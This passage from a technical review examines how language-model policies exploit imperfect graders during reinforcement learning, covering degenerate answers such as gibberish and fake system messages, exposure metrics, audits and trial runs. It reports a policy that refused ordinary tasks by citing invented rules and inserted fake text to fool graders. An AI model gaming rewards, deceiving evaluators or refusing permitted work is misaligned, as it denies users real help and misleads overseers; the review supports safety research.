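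The same distinction limits statistical corrections for noise. If a developer knows how often a grader errs, they can adjust the updates to cancel random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers came from the policy's own mistakes. Training on wrong labels of this kind alone lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points across five mathematics benchmarks.

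### When accepted errors gain on correct answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive an exact condition under which wrong answers become a larger share of the answers the grader accepts. Their grader scores each answer 1 or 0, stays fixed during training and never rejects a correct answer. They replace GRPO's noisy steps with smooth movement along the exact gradient of the average reward.

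Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that the grader accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are errors. The share of correct answers is then *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while *q* rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward goes up, but the correct answers fall from 42 to 38.5 percent. In general, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

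The left side is what the policy loses as accepted answers shift toward errors, and the right side is what it gains from having more answers accepted.

Whether *q* grows depends on how the same parameters affect three groups of answers: correct ones (*G*), accepted errors (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*). For each group, let $\bar{s}$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The share of errors grows exactly when

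$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the second term *hack bias*, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, measures how much learning to favor correct answers over rejected ones also makes the policy favor accepted errors over correct answers. For example, a policy that learns to lay out its solutions neatly may get more of them right but gain even more from wrong solutions that look right. Leakage can also be negative. If careful calculation separates correct answers from both rejected ones and accepted errors, learning it makes accepted errors less likely relative to correct answers.

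They tested the condition in a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. In the main setting, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4*q*, where *q* is the share of errors among accepted answers, so errors should gain on correct answers if *q* is more than a quarter. When errors started at 10 percent, both reward and correctness improved. When they started at 30 percent, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. The directions change as the policy learns, so a developer can't predict the whole run by checking the condition once at the start.

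### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't tell from the records of a run alone whether the grader accepted wrong answers, even if the records include every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter. Their proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so the policy gets the same updates and the records are identical. A monitor that uses only these records will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both.

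Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell from the records which ones. The records would be the same if the right and wrong answers were swapped, so any guess about a particular answer would be right in one case and wrong in the other.

The same reversal means that no remedy is guaranteed to work. An update that reduces errors without reducing correct answers in one world does the opposite in the other. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee improvement either, because it limits how much the share of accepted errors can change (a divergence of 0.02 allows at most 10 percentage points) but not whether the share rises or falls.

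These proofs concern guarantees that hold whatever the truth is, and monitors can still work well in practice. Anyone who reads the answers brings knowledge of the task. For instance, they know that "Thought Process:" doesn't solve an equation, so they can rule out every possible world in which it does. But this knowledge can't come from the grader's verdicts, no matter how many are collected.

### Correcting the policy with audits

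An *audit*, in which someone finds out whether an accepted answer is really correct, supplies this kind of knowledge. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the policy's updates:

1. They estimate the direction that makes accepted errors more likely. Each error found in an audit is divided by its chance of an audit, so if they audit a quarter of the answers, it counts four times.
2. They remove the part of this direction that would change the total share of accepted answers.
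3. They add a step in the opposite direction to the usual reward update.

The added step leaves the total acceptance rate alone, and the grader accepts every correct answer, so whatever probability the accepted errors lose goes to correct answers. If the step is stronger than the reward's push toward errors, the errors decline and correct answers increase. Over a whole run, the share of errors satisfies

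$$q(t) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\bigr)$$

Here λκ is the strength of the correction and *D* is the strongest push toward errors during the run. With *D* = 0.4 and λκ = 1, for example, the bound on the share of errors approaches 10 percent. The bound holds only if audits are accurate and cover every accepted error the policy produces, and the correction stays strong enough throughout the run. If the grader also rejects some correct answers, accepted errors and total correctness can both fall.

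Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was correct in those digits but wrong in the earlier ones. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent answers that the checker rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them.

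The first figure is unsurprising, since auditing every accepted answer amounts to having a perfect grader. The second is more useful, although the task has only one exploit, which the researchers deliberately taught the model, and the audits made no mistakes. Developers could use the same audits more simply by setting the reward to zero for every error they catch. If they audit a quarter of accepted answers, an accepted error receives an average reward of 0.75 instead of 1. In the exponential model above, with a total weight of 10, that difference of 0.25 would turn even odds into about 12 to 1 in favor of correct answers.

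Egashira and colleagues used a cruder method, replacing the faulty checker with the correct one on some training steps. Using the correct checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but the "python" run still collapsed unless they used it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept writing the trigger word and learned to give correct answers along with it. The faulty checker therefore still accepted everything, and the model learned arithmetic only from the steps that used the correct checker.

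## Testing a grader before it is used as a reward

Audits during training cost effort at every step. A developer can catch many of a grader's weaknesses earlier, with four checks before the main run:

1. Measure the grader's accuracy on labeled answers, preferably answers from the policy it will grade.
2. Give the grader degenerate answers, such as gibberish or a bare claim to be correct, and count how many it accepts.
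3. Sample the starting policy to see how often it produces answers of these kinds.
4. Train the policy against the grader for a short time, while a separate evaluator scores the same answers.

### Why accuracy is a weak test

A grader has to be reasonably accurate to be useful. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, graders that were at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Beyond that, more accuracy may add little. They also describe a trained answer checker, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a popular rule-based checker but improved the policy by only 0.8 points more. Raychev and colleagues found with short stories that the most accurate grader can even be a worse reward than a less accurate one.

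*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a grader's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the benchmark's answers differ from the policy's own. A developer comparing two graders should also test both on the same answers. Plesner and colleagues measured each of their model-based graders on the answers of the policy it was training. They note that these figures can't show which grader is better, because precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) depends on how good the policy is.

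Testing a grader on the policy's own answers helps, but the degenerate answers it should reject may be too rare to appear in the test set. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 answers to math problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found only 19 that belonged to any of 14 types of degenerate answer. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 answers has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one. A grader that accepts every degenerate answer could therefore get a perfect score.

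### A more accurate grader that the policy exploited

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a grader that got better at judging fixed answers and then failed as a reward in training. Its graders decide whether the final answer to a math problem is equivalent to a reference answer. The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and improved it by *rejection fine-tuning*. A larger model wrote eight answers to each of about 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o labeled them right or wrong. The small model then wrote several judgments of each answer. The researchers discarded duplicates and judgments that disagreed with GPT-4o, and trained the small model on the remaining 20,000 or so.

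They tested both versions on the hard cases, which are answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On average over four datasets, fine-tuning raised precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and *recall* (the true-positive rate) from 0.49 to 0.62.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against each version of the grader. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. With the fine-tuned grader, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's score fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish. With the untrained grader, the two scores stayed close together.

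The fine-tuned grader's reward also diverged from GPT-4o's on two other datasets, by step 400 on a harder set of math problems and after about 200 steps on general science questions. After training on the science questions, the policy scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.4 percent before.

This experiment used rejection fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what GRPO would have done to the grader. But both methods favor judgments whose verdicts match the labels, and here all the labeled answers came from a capable model trying to solve the problem. Neither method teaches a grader to reject gibberish when it is trained only on such answers. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning would also make the grader more vulnerable than it was before training.

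Even for rejection fine-tuning, the two graders differed in their instructions as well as their training. The untrained grader had instructions to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned grader's instructions included the original question but did not mention nonsense. The missing instruction may account for some of the difference between the two runs.

### Combining a rule with a model

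In all these runs, a rule-based checker graded each answer first, and the model graded only the answers that the checker rejected. This *hybrid* design makes sense because the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer but often rejects right ones, for example when the policy writes 45° and the reference is π/4. The checker from Hugging Face accepted 95 percent of right answers on the MATH dataset, 88 percent on a harder set and only 47 percent on general science questions.

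The table gives the complete hybrid's precision and recall on one dataset, then the best average score the policy reached over six math benchmarks when trained on that dataset.

| Model that checks the rule's rejections | Precision | Recall | Policy's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| Untrained 1.5B grader | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| The same grader after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
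| General-Verifier, another trained 1.5B grader | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

Adding the untrained grader improved the policy by 2.3 points and made training take 25.7 percent longer. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar design, TinyV, that gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added only 6 percent to the time per step. The two middle rows differ by at most a point in precision and recall, so nobody could have predicted from those measures that one of these policies would collapse.

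A hybrid grader does not protect against degenerate answers. The rule correctly rejects gibberish, but the hybrid then passes it to the model, and the policy gets the reward if the model accepts it. The hybrid corrects some of the rule's false rejections but keeps all of the model's false acceptances on the answers the model receives.

The rule needs testing too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested existing checkers with automatically generated wrong answers. The Hugging Face checker accepted all ten answers that contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether that is an error depends on what the developer wants to reward. A stricter checker rejected all ten, but it could read only 76 percent of the test answers, while the first could read 90 percent. Ray's tests are small, with 100 math answers in this comparison, but they show why a developer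 should check whether a stricter rule loses right answers as well as whether it removes errors.

### Testing with degenerate answers

For the second check, Huang and colleagues paired 471 math problems with 13 types of degenerate answer. The table covers four of these types and gives the percentage of problems on which each grader accepted each one. A "claim of authority" is an assertion that the answer is right because of who is giving it, and an "empty explanation" is a statement that the answer can be proved, with no proof given.

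| Grader | Symbols only | Gibberish | Claim of authority | Empty explanation | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 25.5 | No |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 | Yes |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 28.5 | No |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | No |

These rates identify xVerify as safe, but they don't distinguish between the other three. Fine-tuning even halved the grader's acceptance of gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two patterns the policy later exploited.

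Part of the explanation may be that each type covers many different strings, whereas a policy learns the particular string that it happened to produce and that earned a reward. Lyu and colleagues found that a grader's acceptance rate for one string could differ from its average for the type by up to 67 percentage points. The untrained grader accepted one string made of a single symbol 13 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned grader accepted it 63 percent of the time, a much larger gap than the table suggests. A developer should therefore test individual strings, especially ones that the policy has produced.

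Size alone does not make a grader safe. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2 percent of degenerate answers on average, while the math-specialized version of the same size accepted 12.0 percent. Newer models can also have a single serious weakness. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted one symbol-only answer on 84.7 percent of problems but almost never accepted the other tested strings. The related Qwen3.8-27B accepted each tested string on at most 1.5 percent of problems.

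xVerify differs from the other graders in the table because it gives its verdict immediately, without writing any reasoning. In the tests on the rule's rejections, its 0.5-billion-parameter version had a recall of 0.62, exactly that of the fine-tuned reasoning grader, but it accepted hardly any degenerate answers. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version in the hybrid. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose to 21.7 percent, higher than with any of the graders in the previous table.

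Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A degenerate answer can steer a grader's written reasoning toward acceptance, which can't happen if the grader writes no reasoning. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a grader to ignore superficial features of an answer. They didn't test either explanation, and xVerify was trained on different data from the other graders. Its task, comparing a short answer with a reference, is also the easiest kind of grading. The advantage may reverse on open-ended tasks. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size.

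A low acceptance rate can also be misleading. One program that Ray tested, a format checker for structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but it had failed to read any of them, so the result is not evidence that it can tell right from wrong. A fixed list of strings covers only the weaknesses that someone has thought of. In work that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched through the tokens a judge was likely to write and found ones that pushed its false-positive rate above 90 percent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. A policy is unlikely to find such tokens as efficiently as a direct search, so these figures are upper limits.

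### Exposure

A policy can learn to use a loophole only if it sometimes produces the answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the grader's false-positive rate on a pattern, *f*, by the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, *p*. With *N* answers per training step, the pattern's *exposure* is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

This is the expected number of rewards for the pattern in each step at the start of training. Consistent with this, trigger phrases in Egashira and colleagues' experiments did the most damage when the policy already used them often.

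Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It makes a claim of authority in 2.13 percent of them, and the grader accepts 61 percent of these. It gives an empty explanation in 0.59 percent, and the grader accepts 90 percent of those. By false-positive rate, the empty explanation looks more dangerous. The exposures are

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

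so the claim of authority earns more than twice as many rewards at first. These figures come from one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, and the policy did exploit the claim of authority first, at step 60.

To get such runs, the researchers had to make the patterns more common. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produces degenerate answers so rarely that even a grader that accepted them all would give an exposure below 0.03. They first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with degenerate ones. Each of the 14 patterns made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a pattern's frequency was independent of how often a grader accepts it.

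They recorded every exposure, then trained these policies for 300 steps against seven graders. They counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the frequency. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest frequency in 2, but in 5 runs it had neither.

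Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with their four main graders. They used the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the starting policy alone | 0.847 |
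| Static accuracy of the grader | 0.379 |

False-positive rate does well here because graders hardly ever accept most of the patterns, so those are easy to rule out. It is much worse at predicting which of the few serious candidates will be exploited first. The figure for static accuracy is calculated on the assumption that less accurate graders are riskier, so a value below 0.5 means that exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate graders. With only four graders, this may be chance.

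The results also help explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not exploit their untrained grader. Huang and colleagues had suggested that the policy was too weak to do so. Lyu and colleagues used both graders on the same three starting policies. The policy exploited the fine-tuned grader every time and the untrained one once, in the only case where a pattern's exposure to that grader was above about 1.9. The untrained grader was therefore less exposed, but it could still be exploited.

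### Predictions made in advance

The researchers tested exposure more strictly in two further sets of runs, recording their predictions before training. In six *low-share* runs, they added only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

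| Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Accepted by grader | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | – |
| | | | | |
| Single symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Introduction to reasoning that never follows | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | – |
| | | | | |
| Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
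| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | – |

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will start. In the main runs, it started at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, as if a pattern had to be rewarded a few hundred times before the model learned it. For an exposure of 3.3, this predicts a step in the low 80s. In all six low-share runs, exploitation started within the predicted range but early, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step.

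In four *masked* runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had fixed a known loophole. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit next in three of the four runs, while false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, the policy found another only 10 and 20 steps later. Fixing the most exposed loophole therefore barely delayed exploitation, and a developer would need to fix every pattern with a high exposure.

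Exposure predicts only which exploit comes first. Four low-share runs began with the less accepted pattern, the claim of authority, but in three of them the empty explanation had replaced it by step 300. Once most answers in a group are claims of authority, the group's average acceptance approaches 61 percent. An empty explanation, with 90 percent acceptance, then scores above the average, provided the policy still produces one occasionally. In the fourth run the policy had stopped producing empty explanations, and the claim of authority stayed dominant.

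### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The policy exploited the grader only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the problems used. In 7 of those pairs, the policy exploited the grader on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the opposite result. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole cause.

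A plausible reason is that GRPO compares answers within a group, so an answer gets a large advantage when it is the only one accepted. At the start of training, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Exploits that the grader rejects also count. If the grader accepts a share *q* of the policy's answers, the average advantage of a pattern is roughly proportional to

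$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a claim of authority (*f* = 0.61), this value is 0.94 on the hard problems, where *q* is 0.22. On the easy problems, where *q* is 0.64, it is −0.06, so training slightly discourages the pattern even though the grader accepts it more than half the time. For the empty explanation (*f* = 0.90), the value is positive on both sets, at 1.64 on the hard problems and 0.54 on the easy ones.

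Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by the pattern's frequency and got an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The product also identified every first exploit in the main and low-share runs. A developer can calculate it from the same samples, and it is probably the better measure when a training set mixes easy and hard questions. However, Lyu and colleagues did not list it among their main tests in advance, and it missed the same masked run as exposure.

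### What the artificial patterns leave open

The seeding makes these experiments well controlled but less realistic. In the main runs, degenerate answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps when they were left out. The policy was small, the problems had whole-number answers, and the researchers looked only for 14 known patterns.

Policies can find such patterns without help. Huang and colleagues added no degenerate answers, and their policy still found two kinds. It generated 8,192 answers per iteration, 32 times as many as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, so it had far more chances to find a rare pattern.

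This affects how many answers a developer has to sample. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.075 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is at most 0.19, but with 8,192 it could be as high as 6. The threshold of 1.9 may not apply to the larger batch, because each answer has less influence on the update. But a pattern the audit missed could still appear in every step.

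A bigger gap is that these patterns are all obviously wrong. For a grader of stories or advice, the likely exploits are subtler, such as flattery or a confident tone. A developer would need trusted labels to measure how often the policy produces them and how often the grader overrates them.

### A short trial run

A trial run can catch patterns that nobody thought to test. The developer trains the policy against the grader, has a separate evaluator score a sample of the same answers, and looks for a growing gap between the grader's scores and the evaluator's. Reading the answers with the highest rewards also helps, since the evaluator may share the grader's weakness. A trial on hard questions should reveal problems soonest.

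Deciding how long the trial should last is difficult. A trial of 100 steps would have caught the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' low-share runs but none of the failures that Huang and colleagues saw, which took 200 to 450 steps to appear. Repeating the audit at the end of the trial may help, because a pattern that has become several times more common in 100 steps is a warning even if it is still rare.

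One trial may also miss a problem by luck. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. If half of all runs fail, one trial has a 50 percent chance of missing the problem, and three trials have a 12.5 percent chance of all missing it.

If a check reveals a weakness, the developer can train the grader to reject the patterns it wrongly accepted. In the same experiments, this cut the average number of accepted errors during training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found strings that the repaired graders accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time, so the developer needs to repeat the tests after each repair.

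The checks take little compute compared with a failed training run. Lyu and colleagues' audits took about 12 hours on a single modest graphics processor, while each of Huang and colleagues' training runs used 32 much faster ones for about three days.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an audit and a short trial together can predict how training will fail. The researchers trained a model to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features that decided it. A program can compute the right features exactly, so they could train the model with deliberately flawed graders and still know the true quality of every explanation.

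Their audit measures *selection error*, the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations. This is a form of static accuracy, but the test set includes padded, incomplete and irrelevant explanations, which a policy might drift toward. They also record whether the grader's scores are too high or too low on average. The trial run then measures how often the answers in a group get different rewards, since the policy learns nothing from a group with equal rewards.

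One grader checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, but not whether all of them mattered. It had a selection error of 0.21 and scored explanations too highly. The policy learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and the grader's score rose to 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another grader checked only whether the policy had stated the decision correctly. It was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones. Almost every answer soon received the full reward, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps.

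The audit was also right about a language-model grader that had looked risky. At the start of training, the grader scored the policy's explanations 0.88 on average, though their true quality was 0.73, and the researchers informally expected the policy to hack it. But the grader's selection error was only 0.09, and in a single run the policy ended at 0.865, close to the 0.871 average from training on exact rewards.

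The size of the damage was much harder to predict. In the first set of runs, graders that scored too high lowered true quality by about 1.81 × *s* × *u*, and those that scored too low lowered it by about 0.77 × *s* × *u*, where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps with a usable signal. If *s* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.55, a grader that scores too high would lower true quality by 0.20. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with different software and hardware, the first coefficient dropped to 0.57, and the same grader would lower true quality by only 0.06. Padding lowered true quality in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the smaller effect.

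## Training a policy against a grader trained by reinforcement learning

A short trial can't show what happens over a thousand training steps. In two controlled studies, researchers trained graders on labels, then trained policies against those graders at length, using a reference evaluator to score the policies throughout. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, got their highest-rated policies from graders that reason before scoring. Raychev and colleagues usually got theirs from graders that score immediately, even though their reasoning graders were more accurate.

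### Scores that fell and scores that rose

In the Meta and Yale experiment, gpt-oss-120b supplied the graders' training labels and served as the reference evaluator. The non-reasoning Qwen3 graders, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only from its scores. The reasoning graders, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate its reasoning and were then trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies.

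The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gave each. If the grader puts 60 percent on a score of 7 and 40 percent on 8, the reward is 7.4. Two answers in a group therefore rarely get the same reward, so GRPO nearly always has a difference to learn from.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning graders ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, while their score from gpt-oss-120b fell. With a larger grader, the gpt-oss-120b score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter grader. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties of four strengths with that grader and the Llama policy, and none helped.

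The gpt-oss-120b scores of policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning grader eventually got worse, though less so than those trained with a non-reasoning grader of the same size.

The sudden acceleration in these curves suggests that the policies had found a way to exploit the grader, even though the curves alone appear to show that a large enough reasoning grader prevents reward hacking.

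### What the best-rated answers contained

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused each request by citing a made-up rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and it praised the refusal as correct. It also inserted text suggesting that the answer had already ended, which could make the praise look like someone else's assessment. The pattern was consistent across the answers they read.

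For example, one user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing an invented rule, and gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal 9 out of 9. In its reasoning, the grader treated the rule as real, concluded that refusing was therefore right, and found nothing adversarial in the answer.

Policies in preliminary runs had produced adversarial answers, so Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the grading instructions that any answer crafted to get a high score should count as very poor. After finding the refusals, they rewrote the instructions several times, with rules aimed at this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

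The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2. A much larger model of the same generation, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, scored 36.4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, the Llama policy scored 39.1. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

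In a smaller experiment, they trained Llama against a pairwise grader with 8 billion parameters. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. Each group had 28 pairs to compare, and training took about six times as long as with a pointwise grader. The policy scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had learned to add requirements that its own answer met to the user's instruction, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. Training with a non-reasoning pairwise grader led to ordinary reward hacking.

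### Which part of the grader's training mattered

Liu and colleagues then changed one part of the grader's training at a time. The table gives each grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The last column describes how gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained with each grader.

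| Grader | Agreement | Policies' reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 4B reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
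| 8B reasoning, short reasoning | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking |
| 14B non-reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |

The policy hacked the grader with the highest agreement in the table. The 8-billion-parameter grader trained only with GRPO agreed with gpt-oss-120b as often as the 4-billion-parameter grader that was also trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but policies trained against them had opposite results. Static agreement was therefore almost useless for predicting how a policy would score.

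The rubrics, which gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction, raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but they did not prevent reward hacking. The rubrics were apparently not enough for a grader to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's judgments on the answers that policies learn to write.

Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium or high effort and trained graders to imitate it, so that the graders' reasoning would vary in length. The graders wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment, respectively. Policies trained against graders that reasoned longer got higher reference scores. But those graders also had higher agreement, and the short-reasoning grader had fewer training examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning length from the effects of these other differences.

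Graders that had already learned by imitation improved little from reinforcement learning. Between 5 and 10 percent of their judgments had been unusable, for example because the text repeated endlessly, and GRPO reduced this to below 1 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from this stage to better formatting. These graders learned to judge answers mainly by imitation, so their results provide little evidence about how well reinforcement learning teaches a model to judge.

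The graders trained only with GRPO are a better test of that, and the policies hacked them. Graders trained with and without imitation both rewarded bad answers, and gpt-oss-120b, the reference evaluator, recognized only some of those answers as bad. At least for the Llama policy, a high score from gpt-oss-120b meant that the policy had learned to deceive both gpt-oss-120b and the grader. The usual description of this ablation, that imitation makes reasoning graders effective, is therefore misleading.

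### Short stories and the opposite ranking

Raychev and colleagues worked with short stories and used only Qwen3 models. The 32-billion-parameter grader trained on Reddit votes, which outputs a verdict without reasoning, supplied the training labels and also served as the reference evaluator. They trained graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels, using supervised learning for the non-reasoning graders and GRPO for the reasoning graders, without first training the latter to imitate examples of reasoning.

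The policies were trained with *online DPO*, in which the policy writes two stories for each prompt and the grader picks the better one. The grader judges each pair in both orders, and the pair is discarded if the two verdicts cancel out. The remaining pairs go straight into a DPO update. Each run took about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step.

Reasoning graders agreed with the labels more often than non-reasoning graders of every size. To compare the policies, Raychev and colleagues had the reference evaluator judge stories from different points in training and converted its judgments into Elo ratings. The table shows the highest rating reached with a non-reasoning grader minus the highest reached with a reasoning grader. The last column gives this gap as the chance that the reference evaluator prefers the story from the policy trained with a non-reasoning grader.

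| Policy | Grader | Elo gap (95% interval) | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

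Policies trained against non-reasoning graders were rated higher in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals exclude zero. The average gap was 126 points. Averaging each run's five best ratings, which depends less on a single lucky result, gives the same seven out of eight and an average gap of 107 points.

Policies trained with reasoning graders also lost more of their gains, finishing on average 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 points for the others. Larger policies began to decline sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. A more capable policy may find a grader's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues did not identify what the policies were exploiting.

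### How far to trust the story results

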